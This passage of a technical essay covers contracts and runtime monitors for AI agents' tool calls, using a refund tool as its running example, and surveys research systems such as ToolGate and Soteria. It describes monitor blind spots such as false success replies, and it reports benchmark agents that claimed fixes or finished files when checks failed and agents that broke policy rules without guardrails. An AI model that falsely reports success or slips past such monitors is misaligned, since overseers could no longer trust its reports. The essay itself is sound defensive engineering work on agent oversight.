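The contract also specifies two things that the description left open. Earlier partial refunds count against the amount paid, and the server keeps each key permanently, since no clause allows it to remove an entry from `completed`. If the shop wants to delete keys after a day, the author would have to put that in the contract, and the agent would then know not to retry a refund two days later.

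Finally, the contract assumes that calls happen one at a time. If the retry arrives while the first refund is still going through, the key is not yet in `completed`, so both calls could count as NEW. Liskov and Wing make the same assumption for their specifications and rely on a separate mechanism to keep operations from overlapping. The shop's server would need one too, such as one that makes the second call wait for the first to finish.

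### What has to stay true, and what has to stay the same

Some conditions apply to more than one tool. An invariant, in Meyer's terms, is a condition that every routine must preserve. One for the shop could be `0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid` for every order. An invariant may be false while a routine is running, but must be true again by the time the routine finishes. `refund_order` preserves the shop's invariant because the amount is at most `paid − refunded`. If the shop added a tool to reduce an order's price after payment, that tool would have to preserve the invariant too.

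An invariant describes a single state, so it cannot rule out the server forgetting a key. Liskov and Wing handle this with a constraint, which relates any earlier state to any later one. Their example is a set that can only grow. The shop could put the same kind of constraint on `completed`, so that a key, once added, stays there with the same details.

A frame condition is a statement of what a call may change, with everything else left as it was. Without one, a postcondition permits far too much. A server could increase `refunded` by $50 as required and also delete another customer's order. Writing a separate line for each thing that must not change would be hopeless, so Liskov and Wing have a `modifies` clause that lists what may change. It is shorthand for this formula:

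```
∀ x ∈ (dom(pre) − {x1, …, xn}) : x_pre = x_post
```

Here dom(pre) is the set of all objects that existed before the call, and x1 to xn are the listed ones. Every object in dom(pre) that isn't listed must have the same value before and after the call. If the author lists nothing, the operation must not change any existing object.

The formula has two gaps that matter for tools. It covers only objects that existed before the call, so it does not prevent a server from creating a new file. It also covers only changes, so a server could send a customer's address to an advertising company without violating the formula if every record in the shop stayed the same. The contract for `refund_order` closes the second gap by treating outgoing messages as part of the state. Every message adds an entry to `sent`, and the `sends only` clause restricts where new messages may go. The first gap needs a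 similar clause for new files and records.

### Replacing one version with another

A server's operator can replace the code behind a tool at any time. Hoare observed in 1969 that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. Liskov and Wing worked out when a replacement with a different contract is also acceptable. They were writing about subtypes in object-oriented programming, where a program expecting one type of object may receive a more specialised one. Their rules for each operation, leaving aside the translation between the two types' data, are:

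```
precondition of the original      ⇒  precondition of the replacement
postcondition of the replacement  ⇒  postcondition of the original
```

The arrow means "implies". The replacement must not require more than the original or promise less. A caller who knows only the original contract can then use the replacement without noticing a difference.

A contract has to specify what a tool does as well as the types of its inputs and outputs. Liskov and Wing give the example of a stack, which returns the newest item first, and a queue, which returns the oldest first. Both might have a `put` and a `get` with identical types, but a program written for one is unlikely to work with the other. Similarly, two servers could publish identical schemas for `refund_order` even if only one checks the key.

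Here is how the rules apply to some possible changes:

| New version of refund_order | Acceptable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses refunds after 30 days | No | Requires more |
| Guarantees that the provider receives the request within a minute | Yes | Promises more |
| Deletes keys after a day | No | Promises less |
| Emails the customer a receipt | No | Sends data to someone other than the payment provider |
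| Accepts orders with only a deposit paid | Depends | Requires less, but the original guarantees an error |

The last row shows a drawback of the tolerant style. Under the `otherwise` line, a call for an order with only a deposit must return an error and change nothing, and some caller may rely on that. If the contract simply required a fully paid order, a later version could accept deposits without breaking any promise. The author could leave more room for later versions by guaranteeing errors only in particular cases, such as an excessive amount or a reused key.

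Eiffel enforces the rules through its syntax. A programmer who redefines a routine can add to its precondition only with "or", which can never make it stricter, and to its postcondition only with "and", which can never make it weaker. Kramer's *iContract* describes a tool that combines conditions the same way in Java.

Liskov and Wing also considered operations that exist only in the replacement. Suppose the shop's new server has an extra tool for clearing old records, and it deletes refund keys. An agent that never calls the extra tool could still refund an order twice if a colleague's agent has used that tool on the same records. So each new tool has to satisfy the server's constraints, even if `refund_order` is unchanged.

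### What JSON Schema can express

The published input schema already contains one clause of the contract, because its minimum of 1 for `amount` expresses the `0 < amount` part of the precondition. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted a proposal, SEP-2106, that lets schemas include more conditions. Previously, an input schema could use only the keywords for the type, the properties and the required properties. It must still describe an object, but it can now also use keywords such as `oneOf`, which requires a value to fit exactly one of several sub-schemas, and `if` and `then`, which make one rule depend on another.

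The proposal's example is a tool that looks something up by either its ID or its name. Similarly, the shop could let an agent either give an amount or ask for a full refund, with a schema that rejects calls that do both. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, tool authors had often left such rules in the description or in the application's own checks.

The same proposal lets a tool return a list or a single number as structured data. Previously, developers had to wrap such values in an object. FastMCP, a popular Python library, did this automatically, which confused some users. A schema can refer to another schema by its web address, so a malicious tool definition could make a client send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. SEP-2106 therefore prohibits clients and servers from fetching such references automatically. It also recommends limits on how complex a schema may be.

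JSON Schema is still not a contract language, because a schema describes the shape of one value. It cannot relate the state before a call to the state after it, so it cannot express `refunded = old refunded + amount`. It also cannot check `amount ≤ paid − refunded`, because the validator has no access to the shop's records. The shop could make the agent supply `paid` and `refunded` as extra arguments, but standard JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two fields, and the agent might supply the wrong figures.

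OpenAPI, a widely used format for describing web interfaces, has much the same limits. Version 3.0 used a modified subset of JSON Schema, and version 3.1 adopted the full 2020-12 edition, a change that SEP-2106 cites as a precedent. OpenAPI lets an author describe each outcome separately, for example with one schema for a successful refund and another for a reused key, but each schema still describes a single message.

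### Contract languages and planning languages

Eiffel can express most of the contract directly, with `require` for preconditions, `ensure` for postconditions and `old` for earlier values. The condition "no other order changes" is harder to express, because the Eiffel that Meyer describes has no way to write "for every order". The contract's author would have to write a function that checks the orders one by one, and Meyer warns that such a function must not change anything.

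Kramer's iContract supports "for every" and "there exists", but the way it saves earlier values can hide errors. It records a list's state before the call by making a shallow copy, so the new list contains the same order objects as the old one. If the server wrongly changes another order, the change appears in both lists, and a postcondition that compares them will pass. To catch the error, the contract's author would need to copy the balance values before the call.

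The Java Modeling Language (JML) and Dafny have explicit frame conditions. In JML, programmers write a method's contract in special comments in the Java program and list what the method may change under `assignable`. Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier, which tries to prove that the code satisfies its contract for all inputs. Dafny's `modifies` clause has the same purpose as Liskov and Wing's.

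Planning languages come from a different tradition. In the early 1970s, the STRIPS planner represented each action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A planner uses these to find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, which is close to what an agent does when it chooses tools. STRIPS has no arithmetic, so the shop would need a separate action for every combination of balance and amount. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, developed from the same idea and later gained numbers. In PDDL, the central part of the contract is fairly short:

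```
(:action refund_order
  :parameters (?o - order ?a - amount ?k - key)
  :precondition
    (or (completed ?k ?o ?a)
        (and (unused ?k) (is-paid ?o) (> (value ?a) 0)
             (<= (value ?a) (- (paid ?o) (refunded ?o)))))
  :effect
    (when (unused ?k)
      (and (increase (refunded ?o) (value ?a))
           (not (unused ?k))
           (completed ?k ?o ?a))))
```

The two alternatives under `or` are RETRY and NEW. If the key has already been used, the `when` condition is false and the action has no effect. PDDL assumes that an action changes only what its effects list, so the definition needs no frame condition. This is convenient for planning, but nobody has committed to making the tool behave that way. If the real tool also cancels the order, the planner will continue with incorrect information about the shop.

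| Language | Amount within the remaining balance | `refunded` grows by `amount` | No other order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON Schema, OpenAPI | No | No | No |
| Eiffel (1992) | Yes | Yes, with `old` | Only with a function that compares saved copies |
| JML | Yes | Yes, with `\old` | Yes, with `assignable` |
| Dafny | Yes | Yes, with `old` | Yes, with `modifies` |
| STRIPS | Only by listing every combination | Only by listing every combination | Assumed |
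| PDDL with numbers | Yes | Yes, with `increase` | Assumed |

None of these languages has a built-in way to require that data goes only to the payment provider. In JML or Dafny, the author could add a variable like `sent`, but every function that uses the network would then need a contract requiring it to record what it transmits, because a function without one could transmit data unrecorded.

### OWL-S, an earlier attempt

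In the early 2000s, researchers tried to give software agents machine-readable contracts for online services. Companies were then starting to describe their web services in WSDL, the Web Services Description Language, which specifies the messages a service accepts and returns. Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Bringing Semantics to Web Services with OWL-S* that WSDL does not describe what happens when somebody uses the service. A human programmer was supposed to work that out from a description in ordinary language. An earlier paper on the project, *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, gave the example of Amazon, whose WSDL file declared every input and output to be a string of text. At a 2005 workshop of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, one participant asked about "the side effects on the world of any given action" (W3C, 2005).

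The best-known answer was OWL-S, which researchers from universities and companies submitted to the W3C in 2004. *OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) divides the description of a service into three parts. The profile advertises what the service does, the process model explains how to interact with it, and the grounding gives the technical details of the messages. Both the profile and the process model can include inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. For a bookshop, the inputs are a credit card number and expiry date, and the precondition is that the card exists and is not overdrawn. The output is a receipt. The effects are that the buyer becomes the owner of the book and the book goes from the warehouse to the buyer's address.

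OWL-S describes the receipt separately from the sale, whereas an MCP output schema covers only the receipt. An OWL-S author could describe the transfer of money as an effect, using a logical formula in a language such as PDDL. The formulas were awkward to include because OWL-S was based on RDF, a format for simple statements about web resources. OWL-S therefore stored each formula as text that ordinary RDF software would ignore and OWL-S software would extract and interpret.

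OWL-S did not ensure that a description was true, or even consistent. In an extreme example from its documentation, a service's profile advertises a travel agency but its process model belongs to a bookseller. The description is still valid OWL-S. An agent would select the service to book a trip, and the service would ask for a book title. The documentation predicts that the interaction would "break at some point", which gives some protection against a mismatch this obvious but little against a service that quietly charges a card twice. A service could also publish its own quality rating, which the customer was left to verify.

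Few services ever had such descriptions, at least in public. For *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing (2008) searched the web repeatedly during 2007 and early 2008 for descriptions in OWL-S and three similar formats. They found 1,439 valid ones, but only about 65 were outside collections researchers had made to test search software. Companies may have had others on internal systems that the search could not reach. The December 2007 search also found only about 600 public descriptions in ordinary WSDL.

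People close to the project had several explanations for its slow start. Uschold (2004), who worked at Boeing, thought companies first had to learn to use ordinary web services, which most were only beginning to do. David Martin, the editor of the OWL-S submission, agreed that it was early. He added in *Re: Discussion: OWL-S and Industry Adoption* that there were many possible ways to describe services and little shared understanding of their advantages and disadvantages. He was replying to Evan Wallace, who had pointed to immature software tools, a specification that was still changing, and many competing specifications from which OWL-S did not stand out.

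In *Pitfalls of OWL-S*, Balzer, Liebig and Wagner (2004) reported problems in the language itself after using it to build a prototype agent that arranged hotel stays. They had trouble with the validity of OWL-S documents, matching requests to profiles, and carrying out the processes described, and they needed workarounds to get the agent working. They concluded that the shortcomings of OWL-S severely limited its support for finding, combining and running services automatically.

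Bad timing can't be the whole explanation. There were tens of thousands of web services by 2015, but *Semantic Web Service Search* (Klusch, Kapahnke and colleagues, 2015) reported that the public web still had no central directory of services with semantic descriptions. It also said that researchers had yet to properly compare the benefits of such descriptions with the extra work they required. Matching requests to services by logic was also slow. In a 2012 contest, the more elaborate programs took about 2 to 18 seconds to answer a query.

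SAWSDL, the format that did become a W3C standard, lets an author link the elements of a WSDL file to definitions elsewhere, but it does not allow preconditions or effects, the part most like a contract. WSDL 2.0 had no place for them either, as W3C (2005) noted in its comment on WSDL-S, a related proposal that would have added them.

OWL-S was meant for software that could not read ordinary prose. Language models can, so an agent no longer needs a logical formula to work out roughly what a service is for. A formula still has the advantage that an ordinary program can check it, which received less emphasis in OWL-S. For example, given the balances before and after a refund, a program can calculate whether `refunded = old refunded + amount` is true without interpreting anything.

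## How can a contract be checked while the agent works?

Software can test a contract's conditions on each real call, using the actual order, amount and balances. Programmers call this runtime assertion checking, and the component that observes the calls and checks them is the monitor. Checking each call is much easier than proving that the server's code is correct for every possible call, and the monitor may not need the code. But a monitor can check only the calls it observes, so a hundred correct refunds do not guarantee that the next one will be correct.

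For `refund_order`, the monitor would go through these steps:

```
1  before := copy of paid, refunded, completed and sent
2  if neither NEW nor RETRY is true in before:
       block the call and report the agent
3  reply := result of refund_order(order_id, amount, request_key)
4  after := new copy of paid, refunded, completed and sent
5  if the postcondition and frame condition are true:
       commit (accept the reply and let the agent continue)
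   else:
       reject the reply, report the tool, and compensate if possible
```

Compensating means making another change that offsets the damage, such as charging a customer who was refunded too much. The copy in step 1 has to come before the call because the call may overwrite the old values.

### How the JML checker works

JML, the contract language for Java, has a checker that follows much the same steps. *A Runtime Assertion Checker for the Java Modeling Language (JML)* (Cheon and Leavens, 2002) presents it partly as a way to assign blame when a program goes wrong. *The JML and JUnit Way of Unit Testing and its Implementation* (Cheon and Leavens, 2004) shows the code the checker generates for `addKgs`, a method that adds kilograms to a person's recorded weight.

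The checker renames the original method and adds a new one under the old name. When another part of the program calls `addKgs`, the new method tests the precondition and the invariant and saves any old values that the postcondition mentions. It then calls the original method. If the original returns normally, the new method tests the postcondition. If the original throws an exception, which is how Java programs signal errors, the new method tests a separate condition for exceptions and then passes the exception on. Finally, it tests the invariant again.

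If every condition is true, the program behaves as it would without the checker, apart from using more time and memory. JML allows conditions to call only methods that have no side effects, so the checks can't change anything. A monitor for `refund_order` should likewise only read the shop's records.

The example contains a bug that Cheon and Leavens overlooked in the first version of their paper. Under its contract, `addKgs` must throw an exception if the number is negative, but the code adds the number anyway, which lowers the person's weight. The checker would not report this as a failed postcondition until somebody passed a negative number.

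`refund_order` needs an equivalent of the exception check, because its contract guarantees that an error reply means nothing has changed. A server that pays the customer and then reports an error breaks the contract, and an agent that believes the error might request the refund again with a new key.

### Who is at fault?

Findler and Felleisen (2002), in *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions*, start from the same rule as Meyer, which blames the caller for a failed precondition and the supplier for a failed postcondition. Take the order for which the customer has paid $80 and received $30 back, and two calls that go wrong:

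| | Request for $60 | Request for $50, with a false "ok" |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | False, since 60 > 80 − 30 | True, since 50 ≤ 80 − 30 |
| What happens | The monitor blocks the call | The server replies "ok" |
| Refunded total afterwards | $30 | $30 |
| Total the contract requires | $30 | $80 |
| At fault | Agent | Tool |

The $60 request is easy to handle because no money has moved, and the monitor can return an error that gives the $50 limit so that the model can try again. If the monitor had let the call through, the contract's `otherwise` line would still have required the server to refuse it, and a server that paid the $60 would also be at fault.

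*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that automates this sort of correction. ("DbC" stands for design by contract, Meyer's term.) The layer checks each call to a language model against conditions the programmer writes for the model's input and output. If a condition fails, the layer sends the error message back to the model and requests a corrected version, including earlier errors so that the model doesn't repeat them. The programmer's method then runs whether or not the checks passed, and if they failed it can return a safe default, which for a refund would presumably be to pay nothing.

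The paper reports no experiments, so it isn't clear how often the corrections work. The layer's conditions apply only to what the model writes, not to what a tool does, so it could catch the request for $60 but not the false "ok". Using the same repair method on a tool's reply would be unwise, because if the `refund_id` were missing, the model might fill in a plausible one and the reply would pass.

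Blame is harder to assign when one function calls another. Suppose the agent properly requests a $50 refund, but the server's code sends the payment provider a request for $0, and the provider's precondition fails. A monitor that attributed every failed precondition to the agent would be wrong here. The JML checker avoids this mistake by distinguishing entry precondition errors, which are the fault of the method's caller, from internal ones, which arise from calls inside the method's own code.

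Under Findler and Felleisen's more general rule for functions that take other functions as arguments, whoever supplied the bad value is to blame. For example, a refund tool might take an approval function from the agent and be required to call it with a positive amount. If the tool passes −5, it is at fault because it supplied the value, even though the failed condition is on an input. To find who is responsible, Findler and Felleisen write the contract with arrows from inputs to outputs and count how many arrows the condition is to the left of. The function is responsible if the number is even, and its caller if it is odd. The amount passed to the approval function is to the left of two arrows, so the tool is responsible.

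The contract may also be wrong, as some .NET contracts were, and mistakes are more likely when people write contracts for tools they didn't build. A failed postcondition therefore shows that the tool and the contract don't match, but somebody still has to find out which one is wrong.

### Where should the monitor be?

The monitor could run inside the server, run in the client or a proxy between client and server, or be a separate observer that reads the state directly. These placements differ mainly in which records the monitor can read and who controls the monitor.

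| Place | What it can compare | Request for $60 | False "ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the server | Request, reply and the server's own records | Blocked | Missed if those records are wrong or the operator has removed the check |
| Client or proxy | Request, reply and what the server's other tools return | Blocked if the reported balance is correct | Missed |
| Separate observer | Request, reply and the payment provider's records | Blocked | Caught |

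A monitor inside the server has the best access to the shop's data, and an honest developer could use it to find many bugs. But the server's operator controls both the tool and the monitor. The agent receives only the tool's reply, so it can't tell whether the operator has switched the monitor off.

Putting the checks outside the component is an old idea. In *Making the Case for Assertion Checking Wrappers*, Edwards proposed a wrapper for programmers who buy a component in compiled form and can't add checks to its code. The wrapper has the same methods as the component, and the buyer can insert or remove it without the source. A proxy for an MCP server is similar, but the simple version of the wrapper can also read the component's internal data. To test a postcondition, it copies the whole object before the call and compares the copy with the object afterwards. A proxy can't do this with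 a remote server. It can call a lookup tool on the same server, but if the server recorded a refund in its ledger without paying it, the lookup tool will probably report the refund too.

A monitor on the client's side has the advantage that it can apply the contract the agent is relying on. *Modular Enforcement of Supertype Abstraction and Information Hiding with Client-Side Checking* (Rebêlo, Leavens and Lima, 2011) gives an example from a drawing program. The contract for a point forbids moves that would make a coordinate negative, while a specialised type of point accepts such moves and stops at zero. A caller written to the general contract tries to move a point from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). A checker inside the specialised point reports no error, but a checker at the call site applies the general contract and reports the violation, which would otherwise appear only when somebody substituted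 an ordinary point.

If the shop's server began to accept refunds on orders with only a deposit paid, its own monitor would allow these calls, while a client with the original contract would block them. *ToolContractGate* (2026) checks requests on the client's side. It ties a version of the contract to an API specification that the operator has approved, and compares each request with the contract in ten checks. One check tests whether the request declares stronger side effects than the contract permits, so a tool with an undeclared side effect would pass it.

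The observer needs a source of information that the tool doesn't control. The shop could give its monitor read-only access to the shop's account with the payment provider. A customer's agent could check the customer's bank account for the money, although it might have to wait several days. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents whose work other software has to judge. In classic design by contract, the supplier is code whose behaviour people can in principle know, but *Bounded Loops* assumes nothing about the worker and so requires a postcondition judged by "a party the worker cannot reach". A remote tool with private code is in much the same position as that worker.

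### Reading the state after a call

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) distinguish the response channel, which carries the tool's reply, from the effect channel, through which the tool changes the world. For each task, they wrote a verifier that reads the state without changing it and returns true, false or unknown. If the reply is ambiguous, as it is after a timeout, their wrapper waits and runs the verifier. It repeats the call only if the verifier returns false, and waits again if the verifier returns unknown.

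A simulator test of the wrapper used two tasks, a small Gemini model and deliberate faults, such as timeouts and updates that took time to become visible. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, an agent that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72% of its 25 runs, compared with 20% for the agent with the wrapper. On the second task, recording an invoice, the rates were 76% and 20%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the verifier. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with about 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for blind retries.

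However, this wrapper would accept the false "ok", because it runs the verifier only when the reply is ambiguous. To catch the failed refund, the monitor would have to read the payment provider's records after every call, including those that appear to have worked. That adds at least one request per refund, which seems reasonable when money is involved.

The time of the reading also matters. If the monitor reads too early, a refund may not have reached the provider's records yet, and the monitor will wrongly flag a working tool. It can also approve a result that is later undone. In a test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while an outside process put the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported a fix because a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. Separate checks of the outcome rejected all 11 reports. A payment provider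 might similarly accept a refund and cancel it an hour later, so the monitor may need to check more than once.

Some states are hard to read. *A Decade in a Day* (2026), a study of how agents use application software, gives the example of a mapping library that lets a program set the angle of a fill pattern but has no matching function to read it. An agent may also miss a mistake even when it reads the result back. The study found 581 runs in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file failed verification. It sorted 569 runs by whether the agent had independently read the file back, and in 416 of them it had. The study doesn't attribute these failures to a cause, but a definite postcondition would at least give a monitor something specific to compare the result with.

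Checking the frame condition takes more data than checking the postcondition, because the observer has to compare all the other orders before and after the call to confirm that `refund_order` changed none of them. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older desktop software, makes this kind of comparison for a limited set of data. It records files, hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) and database rows before and after each run, and fails a run with unexpected changes even if the agent reports success. A shop could similarly compute a hash of all its other orders before and after the call. It would have to allow for changes other people make during the call, and it would miss changes to anything it wasn't recording.

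### When a failed check comes too late

A monitor can check a precondition before the tool runs and block a refund that fails it, but it can check a postcondition only after the tool has run. If the server refunds $500 instead of $50, the monitor detects the error after the customer has the money. It can still stop the agent from making more refunds or telling the customer something false, and it can alert a person at the shop.

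The damage from some actions can't be undone. *Atomix* (2026) uses the example of an agent that books a trip. The agent can get a refund for a flight it is only holding and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. *Atomix* therefore separates running a tool from settling its effects, and delays irreversible effects until it is safe to release them.

*Cordon* (2026) gives a formal rule for when an agent may commit a group of actions:

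```
commit(T)  ⇒  valid(T, C)  ∧  staged(E)  ∧  recoverable(W, D)
```

The rule allows a group of actions (T) to commit only if the actions satisfy the constraints (C), the effects on outside systems (E) are still on hold, and the system can restore the local state (W and D). The constraints are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy. Once an outside effect is released, *Cordon* can only record it or try to compensate for it.

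Holding back a refund gives the monitor time to examine the request, but it doesn't show what the tool will do, because the tool hasn't run yet. If the payment provider supports two-step refunds, the shop could split `refund_order` into two tools, one that prepares a refund with the provider and another that confirms it. The observer could then read the prepared refund from the provider's records, and the agent would confirm it only if the amount was correct.

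Otherwise the shop needs a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) includes a step that finds the compensating operation for each tool, but some tools have none. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensating correctly is also hard when several agents are changing the same data. The obvious way to compensate for an excess refund is to charge the customer again, but the customer might have spent the money or closed the card, and could reasonably object.

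Compensating for a call can also cause harm if the monitor doesn't know whether the call took effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* counts this as an error even if the final state happens to be correct. Suppose the $50 refund times out and the shop charges the customer $50 to reverse it. If the refund never went through, the customer has now lost another $50. Even a correct reversal leaves some consequences in place. For example, the customer may have bought a new mug because the refund had arrived.

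The false "ok" is a less expensive failure because no money has left the shop, but trying again may not fix it. If the server recorded the request key without paying, it will treat another call with the same key as a retry and return the same false details. If the agent uses a new key, it risks paying twice if the first refund was just slow. The shop should probably pass this case to a person who can check with the provider.

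### ToolGate

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) applies preconditions and postconditions to an agent's tool calls, and its published results include tests with each kind of check removed. It keeps a symbolic state S, which is meant to contain only information that the agent can trust. S is a list of entries that each have a key, a value and a type. In one example, a user asks about the weather, and S begins with the location "New York" and the date "today".

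Each tool t has a precondition P, which is a test on S, and a postcondition Q, which is a test on S and the tool's reply r. When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate searches the collection for the ten most relevant ones and scores them. It then removes any whose precondition is false and rescales the remaining scores:

```
p*(t)  =      p_rank(t) · 1[S ⊨ P_t]
          ─────────────────────────────────
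          Σ over t′ of p_rank(t′) · 1[S ⊨ P_t′]
```

The term `1[S ⊨ P_t]` is 1 if the precondition is true in S and 0 if it is false. Suppose three refund tools have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first requires a receipt number that isn't in S. Their probabilities become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. (The formula describes a random choice, but the algorithm in the paper's appendix simply tries the permitted tools in turn.)

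After the call, ToolGate decides whether to accept the reply:

```
A  =  1  if (S, r) ⊨ Q_t and r is well formed,  otherwise 0

S_next  =  Update_t(S, r)  if A = 1
S_next  =  S               if A = 0
```

If the reply passes, ToolGate adds its contents to S and shows the reply to the model. If not, ToolGate discards the reply, marks the tool as failed and tries the next tool.

The researchers tested ToolGate on two benchmarks. ToolBench has more than 16,000 web APIs, and MCP-Universe has tasks that use real MCP servers. From MCP-Universe, they used the navigation, code repository and financial analysis tasks. The table shows the average success rate across these three groups for two models. ToolChain*, which searches for a good sequence of tool calls, was the best of the rival methods.

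| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate with both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Without either | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| ToolChain* | 51.5% | 34.2% |

Postconditions helped more than preconditions with both models, but the task groups are small. MCP-Universe has 45, 33 and 40 tasks in the three groups. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is only about two tasks per group, which could easily be chance, and the postconditions account for about four tasks per group.

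On ToolBench, ToolGate with GPT-5.2 completed 85.5%, 93.0% and 91.8% of the tasks in three groups, compared with 82.8%, 90.5% and 88.5% for ToolChain*. A second measure was how often a language model preferred each method's solution to a standard one. ToolGate's lead on this measure is about 4–6% in the paper's text but 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points in its results table. With DeepSeek, ToolChain* did better on the third group, by 88.8% to 81.3%. The paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate models' decisions about when to use tools, which doesn't match the system described in the rest of the paper.

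ToolGate rejected 29.4% of the attempted calls on MCP-Universe:

| Reason | Share of attempted calls |
|---|---|
| Made-up values, such as file IDs | 8.4% |
| Wrong format | 5.1% |
| A necessary earlier step was missing | 4.1% |
| **All failed preconditions** | **17.6%** |
| Empty reply | 6.3% |
| Reply did not fit the request | 3.7% |
| Inconsistent update to S | 1.8% |
| **All failed postconditions** | **11.8%** |

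The calls that failed a precondition had no effects, since those tools never ran. About one in seven of the calls that did run failed a postcondition, and ToolGate has no step for undoing those calls. A search or a weather report doesn't need undoing. In the weather example, the first tool's reply lacks the humidity, so ToolGate discards it and calls another tool. But if a refund tool paid the customer and left a field out of its reply, the same procedure would move on to another refund tool and could pay the customer again.

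ToolGate also doesn't establish that a tool is truthful. Q takes only the old symbolic state and the reply, so it can't refer to the state of the world after the call. The postconditions in the examples test whether the reply has certain fields with the right types. A false "ok" from `refund_order` would pass such a test, and ToolGate would then add the refund to S as a trusted fact. Liu and colleagues also derived their representations of the tools from official documentation, so a false claim there could become part of the contract. Some systems, such as *Contract2Tool* (2026), can also use records of earlier calls. The benchmark results are better evidence that the checks catch the model's mistakes and useless replies than that they catch false replies.

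### Contracts for a series of calls

Some of the shop's rules might concern the sequence of tool calls, for example that the agent must look up an order before refunding it. Several systems from the second half of 2026 check such rules. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) writes them as contracts over a sequence of calls, and separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings.

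*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines such rules with a precondition and a postcondition for each tool. One of its rules for an airline is that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the model can't make it up. Before each call, Soteria's monitor tests the tool's precondition and blocks the call if adding it to the record of earlier calls would break a rule. When a call is blocked, the agent looks for another way to continue in a plan that Soteria has tried to verify in advance. When a call goes ahead, the monitor tests the tool's output against the postcondition. If that test fails, Soteria stops the whole task, on the grounds that the contract no longer describes the tool.

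The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover airline service, online retail, and work with files and documents. None of the models broke a rule with Soteria. No rival method avoided violations on more than 93% of the tasks in any benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule when it had no guardrails, and 88% with Soteria.

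The gain in completed tasks is better evidence that the method is useful than the perfect score, because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules that determine the score. The researchers also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Part of the gain in completed tasks came from the monitor. Adding it to a version that already had verified plans raised success on the airline tasks from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash.

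Strict rules can also lead an agent to complete fewer tasks. Without guardrails, Opus finished 30.2% of the file and document tasks, although it broke a rule in more than half of those. With Soteria, it finished 18.6%. One rule for these tasks requires the agent to read back any file it writes, which makes the agent do some of the observer's work.

A language model drafted Soteria's contracts from the policy documents and tool definitions, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. This took a few hours for each benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that when they verify plans, they assume the contracts describe the tools accurately. The monitor tests that assumption only against a tool's output, so an airline tool that reported a cancellation it hadn't made could still pass.

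## What can be established before the first call?

Before an agent makes its first real call, its operator can test the tool, run the server in isolation and record what it does, or look for a proof that the tool does what its description claims. A wrong refund costs nothing in a test account, whereas a monitor detects it only after the customer has the money. Which of these checks are possible depends mostly on whether the operator has the source code.

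| Method | With the source code | With only the ability to call the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can steer inputs towards untested code and observe the program from inside | Can check replies, and also outside records if there is a test account |
| Trial run in isolation | Can run the server in a sandbox and record its files and connections | Possible if the server runs locally, but not if it is remote |
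| Proof | Can prove that the code satisfies its contract | Can prove that a call is safe only if the tool behaves as assumed |

### Generating tests from a contract

In property-based testing, which the Haskell library QuickCheck made popular from 2000, the programmer states a property that should be true for every input, instead of choosing inputs and writing down the expected outputs as in an ordinary test. The library then generates random inputs to look for one that makes the property false. A contract provides most of what this needs, because its precondition identifies the legitimate inputs and its postcondition determines whether each result is right. Cheon and Leavens used JML contracts to judge unit tests this way, although the programmer still had to supply the inputs.

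For `refund_order`, the test could look like this:

```
repeat many times:
    reset the test account and create two paid orders
    repeat 5 times:
        either repeat an earlier call exactly,
        or make a new one with a new key and an amount that is
           1 cent, the remaining balance, 1 cent more than that, or random
        before := copy of the state
        reply  := result of the call
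        after  := copy of the state
        if NEW or RETRY was true in before:
            check the postcondition and the frame condition
        else:
            check that the reply is an error and nothing changed
```

The test deliberately includes calls that fail the precondition, because the contract's `otherwise` line guarantees an error for them.

If the library made up every key at random, it would almost never use the same key twice and so almost never test the RETRY branch. If each call after the first instead has a one-in-three chance of repeating an earlier call, about 80% of five-call sequences contain a repeat (1 − (2/3)⁴).

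Suppose the server ignores the key. Eventually, the library refunds $20 of an $80 order and repeats the call. The refunded total rises to $40, although the contract requires it to stay at $20. The library then "shrinks" the failing sequence by removing calls and reducing numbers as long as the test still fails.

Shrinking can hide how serious this bug is. The smallest failing example is a one-cent order that the test refunds in full and then refunds again with the same key. The server has nothing left to pay, so it returns an error, but the contract requires it to return the details of the first refund. A programmer who saw only this example might think the bug was just an unhelpful error message. To avoid this, the test should report each broken clause of the contract separately.

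This procedure requires a test account that the tester can reset and records that the tester can read, but not the source code. A tester who sees only the tool's replies would miss a false "ok", as would a monitor in the client.

### Testing web interfaces against their schemas

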